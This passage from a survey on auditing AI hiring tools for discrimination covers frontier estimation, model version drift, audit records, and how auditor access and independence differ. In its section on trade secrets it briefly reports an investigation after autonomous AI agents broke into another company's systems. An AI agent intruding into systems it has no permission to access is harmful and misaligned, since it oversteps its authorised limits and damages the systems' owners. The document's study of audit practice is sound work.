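A company may want to prove that it has searched enough for a less discriminatory model. Retraining a model from a different random starting point can change its disparity while leaving its accuracy about the same, so a developer could go on looking indefinitely. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a rule for when to stop. As the developer retrains, the method calculates an upper limit, valid with high probability, on how much improvement further retraining could bring. The developer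 could show that limit to a court, but it covers only the kind of retraining the developer tried. If the hiring tool penalises employment gaps, removing that input may reduce the disparity more than retraining from a thousand new starting points.

### Estimating what a large model could achieve

A claimant who cannot train a rival model could instead use the small-model method of Cen and colleagues to estimate the Pareto frontier. With a small sample of the employer's training data and some test data, she proceeds as follows:

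1. She trains a set of small models on the sample. Each one minimises its prediction error plus a penalty for the gap between the groups' average predictions, and she varies the weight of the penalty to get different trade-offs.
2. She plots each model's error and gap on the test data and joins the lowest points. This line is the frontier for small models.
3. If she can afford it, she repeats the exercise with other model sizes and amounts of data.
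4. She fits a formula to the frontiers she has found.
5. She puts the size of the employer's model and of its training data into the formula, and reads off the smallest gap achievable at the employer's level of error.

In simplified notation, the formula is:

$$L(\Delta) = C_1 + \frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}} + \frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}} + h(\Delta)$$

Here *L* is the lowest error achievable with a gap of Δ, *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and *D* is the number of training cases. Three more constants control the height, tilt and position of the curve *h*. The method works because *N* and *D* do not appear in *h*. A bigger model or more data lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape, so the claimant can learn the shape without much computing power. Cen and colleagues derive the formula as an upper limit on the error, under simplifying assumptions about the data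 and how well models learn.

The test of the formula used 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each and neural networks of four sizes, from 8,080 to 423,040 parameters. Each size was trained three times at each of 100 penalty weights, for a total of 1,200 models. The fitted curves followed the measured frontiers closely, though not perfectly, and the frontiers shifted with model size much as the formula predicts. Both results held even though the artificial data broke one of the formula's assumptions.

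A defendant could object to these results on several grounds. Cen and colleagues say that seven models could be enough because the formula has seven constants, but seven results would leave nothing to check the fit against. They kept the amount of data fixed, so the experiments did not test the term for *D*. A model with a billion parameters would be more than 2,000 times as large as the largest one they trained.

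Several sets of constants also fitted the same results. Going from the smallest network to the largest lowers the error by about 0.095 with one set and 0.108 with another. This difference matters because, where the frontier is nearly flat, a small mistake in its height can greatly change the smallest gap that appears achievable.

Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative because the models a claimant finds can't be better than the true frontier. But they also suggest that she might choose a curve lying entirely below her results, which would make the employer's model look further from the frontier. In one of their examples, the curve extrapolated from small networks ran below what the larger networks achieved. Cen and colleagues suspect that the larger networks were poorly trained, but the curve may instead have been too optimistic, and a court would need some way to tell which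 explanation is right.

A court might also insist on seeing an actual alternative instead of an estimate that one exists. Cen and colleagues suggest that the estimate could still support a request for the data or model access that the court had earlier refused. For now, this seems the most realistic use of the method.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A competitor could copy a model from its parameters, and training data may contain personal information. The law often supports these limits. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy statute does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that European data protection law requires regulators' measures to be necessary and proportionate. Even query access carries some risk, because people can imitate a model or extract some of its training data by querying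 it many times.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce these risks. A company can let auditors run analyses remotely without letting them copy the model. In one version, the auditor writes and checks her program on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs it on the real ones. For the hiring tool, she could write a program that calculates impact ratios for each job and receive only the resulting table. No applicant's file would leave the company, but she would have to trust that the company had run the program on complete records.

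Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts can also protect secrets. Financial auditors work under them, and one covered the application records that pymetrics gave researchers. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from their competitors. Companies have good reason to control an auditor's access to trade secrets, but with these protections available, secrecy is a weak reason to refuse it.

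The terms of an auditor's access matter more than where the auditor works. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even the access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. The Upstart monitor had much more freedom. Under the agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), it chose the tests after consulting the parties and reviewing what data Upstart held.

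A regulator can avoid most of the expense by having the company run the tests and report the results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had such an arrangement with Upstart, which periodically tested its model for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, sent the agency the results and documentation, and researched less discriminatory alternatives. Under this kind of arrangement, the regulator depends on the company's work unless it checks some of the results.

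*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows how small such a check could be. The parties publicly select one sample, the company runs its model on all of it, and each later auditor reruns only a small part to verify the reported statistics. For a margin of precision *g*, the company's work grows in proportion to 1/*g*² and each auditor's in proportion to 1/*g*. Ignoring constant factors, a margin of 0.01 means 10,000 evaluations for the company and 100 for each auditor. The auditor still needs a way to run those 100 cases on the real model.

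## Whether the tested system is the one in use

An auditor can measure a hiring tool correctly but test a different version or configuration from the one an employer uses. Suppose she tests it in March on the vendor's demonstration account, with a cut-off score of 60. By October, the employer is screening applicants with a newer version, a cut-off of 70 and its own job descriptions. Even if her figures are right for the demonstration account, they may be wrong for the people the employer has rejected.

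### How one tool gives several results

Changing the cut-off can change the finding even when the scores stay the same. At a cut-off of 60, the tool might recommend 60% of men and 54% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. At 70, it might recommend 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. The cut-off also affects how consistent the tool looks. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) used language models' CV scores from seven runs to recalculate how often a CV's label flipped between fit and unfit at each cut-off from 5 to 95. Flips were most common where many CVs scored near the cut-off, and the flip rate for the least consistent model peaked at 6.0%.

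The customer's settings can also affect the results. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact at some of the positions that pymetrics screened for and none at others. In the experiments by Karvonen and Marks, gaps appeared when the prompt included an employer's own description of its culture. An audit of the vendor's default settings would miss both effects.

Even the same tool with the same settings can produce different impact ratios for different applicant pools. Suppose it recommends 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. At one employer, half of the men and half of the women are qualified, so it recommends 50% of each. At another, half of the men but only a quarter of the women are qualified, so it recommends 50% of the men and 35% of the women, a ratio of 0.70. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some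 fairness measures stay constant under this kind of change while others can drift. In this example, the recommendation rate among qualified applicants stays at 80% for both sexes, but the impact ratio falls from 1.00 at the first employer to 0.70 at the second.

An auditor who has to guess who the applicants are faces the same problem. In a simulation with data from US states, *P2NIA* (2025) found that testing one state's model on people from any other state gave a considerably biased estimate of its fairness. Invented applicants are even less like a real pool. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports an impact ratio of 0.774 in one of 34 comparisons, but sensibly calls it a screening statistic, because 24 invented profiles are not a population. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) also asks auditors to justify any threshold they carry over from another population.

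### A venture-capital test repeated after a year

An employer can look up its own cut-off and applicants, but it may not control which version of the model it uses, because many tools send requests by model name to a language model that an outside provider runs. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether the results of an audit of such a model still hold after a year.

The task was to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning app, and decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Each name signalled a gender and one of six origins, such as white American, French or Roma. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 founder profiles, and each model judged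 every profile 25 times per run.

Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. The first round covered four models. Within nine months, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the platform Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the access path Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name. The table compares the four models with the successors their providers offered a year later. The advantage is the average investment in founders from elite universities minus the average for other founders, counting a refusal as zero. Cohen's *d* is this advantage divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

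| Provider | Elite advantage, 2025 model | Elite advantage, successor in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | €16,950 (*d* = 0.47) | €24,987 (*d* = 0.34) |
| **Google** | €32,141 (*d* = 0.42) | €21,051 (*d* = 0.41) |
| **DeepSeek** | €31,421 (*d* = 0.24) | €75,055 (*d* = 0.77) |
| **Mistral** | €24,084 (*d* = 0.23) | €19,691 (*d* = 0.51) |

Every model favoured the elite universities, but the size of the advantage is hard to predict from one model to the next. Even the direction of change can depend on the measure. Mistral's *d* more than doubled although the gap in euros shrank, because the new model's amounts varied much less. With DeepSeek, the bias shifted from the amounts towards the decision to fund, so an auditor relying on the old model's results would have looked for it mainly in the wrong decision. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and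 gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The new one funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more.

GPT-4.1 is the most interesting case because its name had not changed. Facchini sent identical prompts in both years to the same dated snapshot, which OpenAI offers as a fixed version. The elite advantage fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and an advantage for French over white American names disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects detected a change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005). But none of the nine individual changes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing when Facchini treated the founder's name as the unit of analysis. With only 36 names, this kind of joint test also tends to produce slightly too many false positives, so the evidence of a change is fairly good but not conclusive.

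A repeat five weeks later gave GPT-4.1 almost the same *d* as in September 2026 (0.38 against 0.37), which suggests that the change over the year was more than noise. Other models were less steady. Over the same five weeks, the elite advantage of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to about €71,000, although the model's name stayed the same. The *d* for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but the drop was not significant at the level of names. Facchini repeated each model only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary when a model hasn't changed. Whatever the cause, a figure from a single day may not hold the following month, which is a problem for anyone relying on the audit.

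### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a named model can change. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is delivered, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider retires the model, or the name starts to return a different one. Anthropic documented version drift in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Google documented product drift that October, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been out for eight weeks, to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

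The distinction helps an auditor decide what to ask the provider, but the auditor usually can't draw it from the outputs. Facchini offers version drift only as an interpretation of the change in GPT-4.1, since OpenAI could also have replaced the model behind the name.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives some idea of how much the configuration behind a fixed model name varies. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request repeatedly to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 responses. Each came with a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served the request. The GPT-4.1 snapshot that Facchini tested returned 163 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 8.4% of responses. A new code may reflect only different hardware, so these results don't prove that the model's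 decisions changed. An auditor therefore cannot use the codes to determine whether she is still testing the same system, and OpenAI has since marked them as deprecated.

A test of the model's behaviour is more informative. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and some providers reveal the probabilities it gave to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and watched for shifts in the probabilities for the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 services. This result is compatible with the rotating codes, since the periods differ, many configurations may give the same answers, and Chauvin and colleagues ignored small shifts to avoid false alarms. When they asked some providers about suspected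 changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply.

Facchini read the public terms and documentation of the five providers and Together AI, and found no contractual guarantee that a model would stay the same or that customers would be told of changes. In their documentation, providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, but they can edit that documentation at any time. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three for the models in the study, although OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

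### Does the bias outlast the model?

From these results, Facchini develops a theory of *evidence anchoring*, based on whether a bias is found in one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If the whole class shares the bias and an outside provider controls the model, the bias persists while the evidence for it goes out of date. Facchini suggests that auditors could test the class instead, or that regulators could require providers to keep versions stable and identify them.

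The elite advantage did persist. It was positive in all 16 runs of the language-learning pitch. When Facchini gave six models six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is a lenient test of the theory, because Facchini chose the elite advantage partly for being large and common to all the models, and wrote the theory after the first two rounds. The evidence also comes from one investment task, and education is relevant to an investor and is not a protected characteristic. Effects of origin, which are closer to what a discrimination audit measures, were much less stable. However, the study used only three names per gender for each origin, and nobody had checked how people perceive those names.

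Hiring studies support the claim only in part. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an earlier test in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. But in the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Someone who assumed that the 2023 bias applied to language models in general would have predicted the wrong direction for most of the later models.

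In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had models from ten providers choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The finished models tended to prefer younger, female and Black candidates, but the penalty for being older ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. If younger candidates advanced half the time, those penalties would give impact ratios of about 0.98 and 0.75, only the second of which is below the four-fifths threshold. Bone and colleagues also compared each finished model with its base version, before the last stages of training. Eight of the ten became less favorable to older candidates, and IBM's Granite 4 went from no age penalty to one of 10 points. A provider can thus create much of a model's bias in a routine training step that it may repeat for each new release.

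Facchini is right that test evidence applies only to the model tested, though the claim that a whole class of models shares a bias holds for the direction of some biases among recent models. A finding about a class is a good reason to test a particular hiring tool for the same bias, but it can't establish whether that tool passes. The finding can also become true by definition if the auditor decides which models form the class after seeing which ones share the bias.

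Testing a class of models reveals one harm that separate audits miss. Bone and colleagues found that 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones would probably be rejected by at least nine of the ten models. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model may therefore gain little by applying to another employer that uses a different provider.

A vendor that trains its own model can also evaluate the training procedure, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes, by repeating it many times and reporting how often the resulting model misses its targets. If 20 retrained hiring models all passed, the vendor could say with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than about 14% of the time. This bound would apply to later versions only while the procedure and the kind of data stayed the same.

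### When to repeat an audit

A fixed audit interval is easy to enforce, and New York City's law on hiring tools sets it at one year. But three of Facchini's four models lasted less than a year, and the Gemini redirect would have made an audit obsolete within weeks. If nothing has changed, the employer pays for an audit it may not need.

Requiring a new audit when the system changes avoids both problems if someone reports the changes. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, retraining counts as one only if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it. A vendor that announces monthly retraining from the start may therefore never trigger a new assessment, though it has to describe the planned changes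 in its documentation. *Update Opacity* (2026) says that a change to the purpose for which the system was assessed does require a new assessment, while new thresholds have to be covered in the documentation and monitoring, although a new threshold can affect an impact ratio more than a new model can.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives an example of how hard it can be to tell when a system has become a new one. A provider retrains a hospital's triage software every night for a month and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario also argues that the Act gives no test for whether two configurations running at the same time count as one system. An employer that relies on an audit of the vendor's demonstration account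 needs such a test to establish whether the audit covers the system it uses.

Monitoring can detect unannounced changes. The method of Chauvin and colleagues costs about 14 cents per model per year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 and $332 for the two alternatives they tried, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities the method needs. An alarm also doesn't show what changed or whether any group is worse off, so they suggest using it to trigger a fuller investigation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds no standard or guidance that explicitly connects drift detected by the security monitoring the Act requires to the review for substantial modification.

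A disparity can also change when the model doesn't, so monitoring the model is not enough. At Barcelona's employment agency, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed considerably over five years. Galdón-Clavell lists changes in candidates, the labour market, analysts' habits and the platform as possible causes of such drift. The agency could not check whether the platform had changed, because the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked.

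The best arrangement combines all three. The employer would run a small set of matched cases every week and track selection rates with a sequential test. It would commission a new audit after an alarm, a provider's notice, or a change to the prompt or cut-off, and at least once a year. The weekly set would catch only large shifts. Even with 5,400 calls per run, Facchini's comparison could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.18 in *d* in the elite advantage when generalising beyond the names tested. Finding no significant change is therefore weak evidence that the system is stable.

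### Records that tie a result to a system

For someone to check later whether an audit still applies, the auditor has to record what she tested in enough detail to recognise it again:

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| **Version** | The model name requested, the name returned with each response, and the access path |
| **Configuration** | The full prompt, model settings, filters, cut-off and job description |
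| **Dates** | The time of every request and of every known change |
| **Inputs and outputs** | Every case as sent and every answer as received, including failures |
| **Live sample** | Real applications drawn at random from the employer's logs, with their results |
| **Analysis plan** | The main measure, comparison groups, exclusions and pass mark, all dated before the test |

Labels are a poor substitute for these records. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) accepts the text sent to the model, but not the name of the test condition, as evidence of the prompt. Without that text, the paper allows no claim about the prompt's effect. A missing version identifier limits claims about a particular model but does not show that the wrong model ran.

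Facchini's study shows why such records matter. The 2025 program did not save the model name returned with each response, so the program's code is the only evidence that this round used GPT-4.1. OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back far enough to confirm it. The prompts are better documented. The 2025 files also included an alternative prompt that limited the investment amounts, and a reader might have suspected that it caused the change. But Facchini had saved every prompt as sent, and the files from the two years are identical.

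*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's documentation duties into questions for providers. It asks them to log the date of each relevant change, the person responsible, the stage of development and the justification. An auditor could use such a log to see at once whether the system had changed since her test.

A record also has to be trustworthy. *AuditWeave* (2026) distinguishes provenance, being able to reconstruct what led to a decision, from integrity, being able to show that nobody has altered the record since. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the model inside protected hardware that signs a record of each decision. A third party could then confirm that the approved model and prompt were loaded, that the file assessed was the one submitted, and that the output is unaltered.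 Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a similar approach as a complement to testing the model's behaviour from outside. They note that it needs the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that commercial AI services do not yet have.

An easier check is to draw real applications at random from the live logs, run them through the tested system, and compare the results with those the employer recorded. If the live system treats 5% of applications differently, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Some mismatches may occur because the system gives different results for the same application, like the flipped labels in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. The auditor should therefore run each application twice and see whether the recorded results differ from hers more often than her two runs differ from each other. Telling the two rates apart takes a larger sample. She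 should choose the sample herself, because a company could present an unrepresentative system or report its results selectively.

The analysis plan prevents a different mistake, choosing the measure after seeing the results. From one DeepSeek model to the other, the elite advantage fell by more than two thirds among funded founders but more than doubled among all founders. Both figures are correct. Before the first call in the six-pitch test, Facchini fixed a plan that named the amount among funded founders as the outcome, but later based the main comparison on the amount for all founders. Facchini published the plan, the departures from it and both sets of results, which were nearly the same. However, the plan was a private dated document, and public registration would have been stronger evidence of its date.

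A plan should also give the origin of each pass threshold. Yashwant and colleagues label every threshold in their testing software as taken directly from law, extended from law by analogy, or chosen by policy in advance. They describe their 0.8 threshold as a direct use of the four-fifths rule. That rule compares the selection rates of real groups, but they apply the threshold to how often candidates stay on a shortlist after the software adds a sign of group membership, so "by analogy" would be more accurate.

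## Internal auditors, hired auditors and outside investigators

An auditor can plan a test carefully and record every step, and still have no way to obtain the employer's data, publish the results or make anyone act on them. Whether she can do these things depends largely on whom she works for. The usual position is this:

| | Internal auditor | Hired external auditor | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
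| **Access** | Code, data, staff and unreleased versions | Whatever the contract provides | Queries, public records and data from volunteers |
| **Timing** | From the design stage onwards | When the client chooses | Usually after release |
| **Independence** | Works for the company | The client selects and pays her | No tie to the company, but may need its cooperation |
| **Freedom to publish** | Little | Depends on the contract | Wide, but with legal risks |
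| **Power to compel change** | Can advise managers to delay or cancel a release | Can only recommend | Publicity and lawsuits |

Among outside investigators, regulators can also demand records and bring enforcement cases.

### What auditors report about their work

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini quantified some of these differences. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They also interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit. These 56 included 12 internal auditors, 16 hired auditors and 11 outside investigators, and people could choose more than one role.

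None of the internal auditors lacked the access they needed to data or to technical parts of the system, but 58% of the hired auditors and 50% of the outside investigators did. These percentages are rough. If ten outside investigators answered the question, for example, the 95% interval around 50% would run from about 19% to 81%. But the difference between internal and hired auditors is large enough to take seriously.

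Access gave auditors little influence. Of 43 auditors who answered questions about unmet needs, 65% could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time, and 53% could not require changes before a system went into use. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that nobody made.

The auditors surveyed published very little about their audits, although 82% of respondents wanted the law to require disclosure of at least the key results. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and only four to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients.

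Respondents who named "best in class" auditors tended to pick people who publish their audits, such as Raji and Buolamwini. Costanza-Chock and colleagues take this as a sign that publishing doesn't reduce trust in an auditor. This is weak evidence, because respondents were unlikely to name auditors whose audits they had never seen.

### Auditing a system before release

An internal auditor can find a problem before the system has rejected anyone, while the developers can still change it easily. News outlets reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. An internal auditor can also compare versions that outsiders never see. In the hiring example, she could notice that the tool deducts points for employment gaps, have the developers train a version that doesn't, and measure both. A claimant looking for a less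 discriminatory alternative would have to ask a court for the materials to do the same.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe how such an audit can run alongside development. It has five stages, and each leaves records that a later external auditor could use:

| Stage | What happens | Main records | Use to an external auditor of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
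| **Scoping** | Auditors review the product's purpose and whom it might harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Shows which harms the vendor foresaw |
| **Mapping** | They identify who built each part, interview them and begin listing possible failures | List of people involved, system diagram, interview notes | Shows whom to question and how scores become decisions |
| **Artifact collection** | They gather the developers' documents and check for gaps | Checklist, descriptions of the data and the model | Shows whom the training data covered and how the model performed by group |
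| **Testing** | They try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results, chart of risks | Provides results to check and tests to rerun |
| **Reflection** | They compare the results with the company's principles and plan repairs | Repair plan, design history file, summary report | Shows whether anyone acted on a known disparity |

Much of this comes from older industries. The list of possible failures follows a method from safety engineering called *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which a team works out in advance how a product could fail. The auditors use the list to decide what to test, then update it with the results. The *design history file* collects the documents from every stage and is modeled on a file that medical device makers have to keep.

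That file would probably be the most valuable record for an external auditor, because it should let her reconstruct the main decisions. If the vendor had tried a version of the hiring tool without the employment-gap penalty and rejected that version, the file should show who made that choice and why.

She would need to check when each document was written, though. Raji and colleagues expect some documents to be missing, and suggest that internal auditors write the missing ones themselves or have the developers write them retroactively. A description written during the audit may be accurate, but it is poor evidence of what the developers knew when they built the model.

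Companies also have a reason not to create such records. Several people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that companies, or their lawyers, avoid looking for bias because knowing about it could expose them to legal liability. The more a design history file would help a claimant, the greater the legal risk to the company, so companies are unlikely to create the most useful files under a voluntary framework.

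Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented products. One is a photo booth that detects smiles, which might exclude autistic people or people from cultures where people don't smile for formal photographs. The other screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death, so the audit might lead the company to cancel the project. The examples make the procedure easy to follow but don't show that it prevents harm in practice.

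Another weakness is that the auditors judge the product against the company's own principles, so a hiring tool could satisfy the company's idea of fairness and still violate Title VII. A company that adopts the framework for hiring should add the legal tests to its audit criteria.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Eight of the nine people who wrote the framework worked at Google. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google later dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that turned out to be central to its product plans. An internal auditor's access is much less useful if managers can remove her when she uses it.

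### Choosing and paying the auditor

A hired auditor can look inside a system without depending on its maker for her career. If she specialises in hiring tools, she may also have seen the same mistake at several vendors, which an employee of one company would not have. For an employer without its own auditors, hiring one may be the only practical way to get its system examined in depth.

A hired auditor's contract determines what she can see and publish. HireVue, for example, controlled the scope of ORCAA's audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. ORCAA's chief executive, Cathy O'Neil, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that if she insists on disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me".

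A client can also decide not to hire an auditor again. *Outsider Oversight* collects evidence on how this affects auditors in fields where auditing is older. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately under an arrangement in which their pay came from a common pool instead of the audited firm. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector pick lenient ones and are less likely to return to a station that fails their car. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

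Auditors seem to favor a client more when they also sell it other services. Emissions testing stations with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits, and pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives who bought other services from them. But one study found no loss of quality in expert reports for takeover targets. The evidence on making companies change auditors regularly is also mixed, since a new auditor has to learn the business.

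None of these studies concerns discrimination audits, but their findings probably apply to them. A second inspector can expose a lenient emissions test by measuring the car again. But the auditor of a hiring tool chooses which groups to compare, how large a difference to tolerate, and whether to pool different jobs, so she can favour her client without making an identifiable error.

*Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay her. It warns that an audit may in practice be no different from an internal one if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets her scope and access, and is required to do little with the results. ORCAA's audit of HireVue met most of these conditions.

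### Testing without permission

Outside investigators can ask questions that a company might not pay to have answered. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They compared error rates by skin type and gender together and found that the software did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, a gap that a single figure for overall accuracy would have hidden.

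Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 follow-up study. The companies named in the first audit had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had large gaps. The comparison is good evidence that the publicity caused the improvement, but it isn't proof, because companies were not assigned to the first audit at random.

According to *Outsider Oversight*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a United States government agency, regularly tested face recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until after *Gender Shades*. The agency therefore missed for years that such software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

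Outsiders can also test without warning. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods. A vendor that knows when an auditor is coming could prepare in the same way.

Outside investigators usually arrive late, when a hiring tool, for example, may already have rejected thousands of people. They also often have trouble getting access to the system. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed campaign groups. Companies can also put a service behind a paywall or forbid testing in their terms of use.

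A journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said the law was probably the biggest barrier to the work. Collecting public data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service, and the journalist feared prosecution for this under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Act. But the journalist said the courts were divided and prosecution was still a threat.

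Outside investigators can also gain access to a system through a lawsuit. As part of a legal settlement, the ACLU had to demand access to study discrimination in Facebook's advertising. It represented fair housing groups, a trade union, and individual job seekers and consumers. Most rejected applicants have neither the money nor the legal claim needed to do this.

Outsiders also have to work out which systems to examine. *Outsider Oversight* suggests a national database of complaints about algorithms, like those regulators use to spot dangerous drugs. The database would need to correct for differences in who complains, because residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad streets. The problem is worse for hiring tools, because applicants may not know that software rejected them.

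### Two studies of pymetrics

Researchers have examined pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring tests, under two different arrangements. In the first, the company paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check one of its central claims. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that pymetrics claims to test each model against the four-fifths rule before releasing it, and to retrain the model if necessary.

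The auditors read the company's code and tested it on deliberately biased data. They found that pymetrics had trained the seven models they inspected under a constraint against adverse impact, as the company claimed. Auditors need a company's cooperation to answer questions like this, because an outsider who could only play the games and see the recommendations could not tell how pymetrics had trained the models.

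*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), the published account of the audit, has eight authors, four from Northeastern and four from pymetrics, including its chief executive. After pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter. *Outsider Oversight* adds that the company helped frame the auditors' questions. These are good reasons not to call the audit independent, but they don't show that its conclusion was wrong. The audit examined how pymetrics built its models, and could not establish how real applicants fared at each employer.

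In the second arrangement, pymetrics gave its records to a university research team without hiring the team. Bommasani and colleagues studied those records, found adverse impact at individual positions, and published the contract with their study. The contract describes the main research question as whether pymetrics' models favour and reject the same people across different clients, but it also allows comparisons between groups, a term broad enough to cover adverse impact.

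The contract let the researchers publish as long as they showed pymetrics a draft 30 days in advance. The company could require them to delete its confidential information but nothing else, and it could delay publication for up to another 30 days to file a patent. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problems and have the paper mention the fixes. Neither side could use the other's name in advertising without written consent, a term that would have prevented a dispute like the one over the 2021 audit.

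Pymetrics still had considerable control. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the researchers would have had to stop using the data. They would have kept their right to publish, so the company could have prevented further findings but not suppressed the results they already had. The researchers also relied on pymetrics to supply complete records and run their simulation of applicants applying to every job.

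The two studies are compatible because they examined different stages. The 2021 auditors could see how pymetrics built its models but not what happened in use. The later researchers had four years of results but could see little of how the models had been developed. Someone judging the vendor would want both kinds of evidence.

The second arrangement may be hard to repeat. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. This is sensible because vendors with more to hide are less likely to volunteer their data.

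### California's rules for hired auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on private AI auditors. The first, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and that are necessary to comply with state law.

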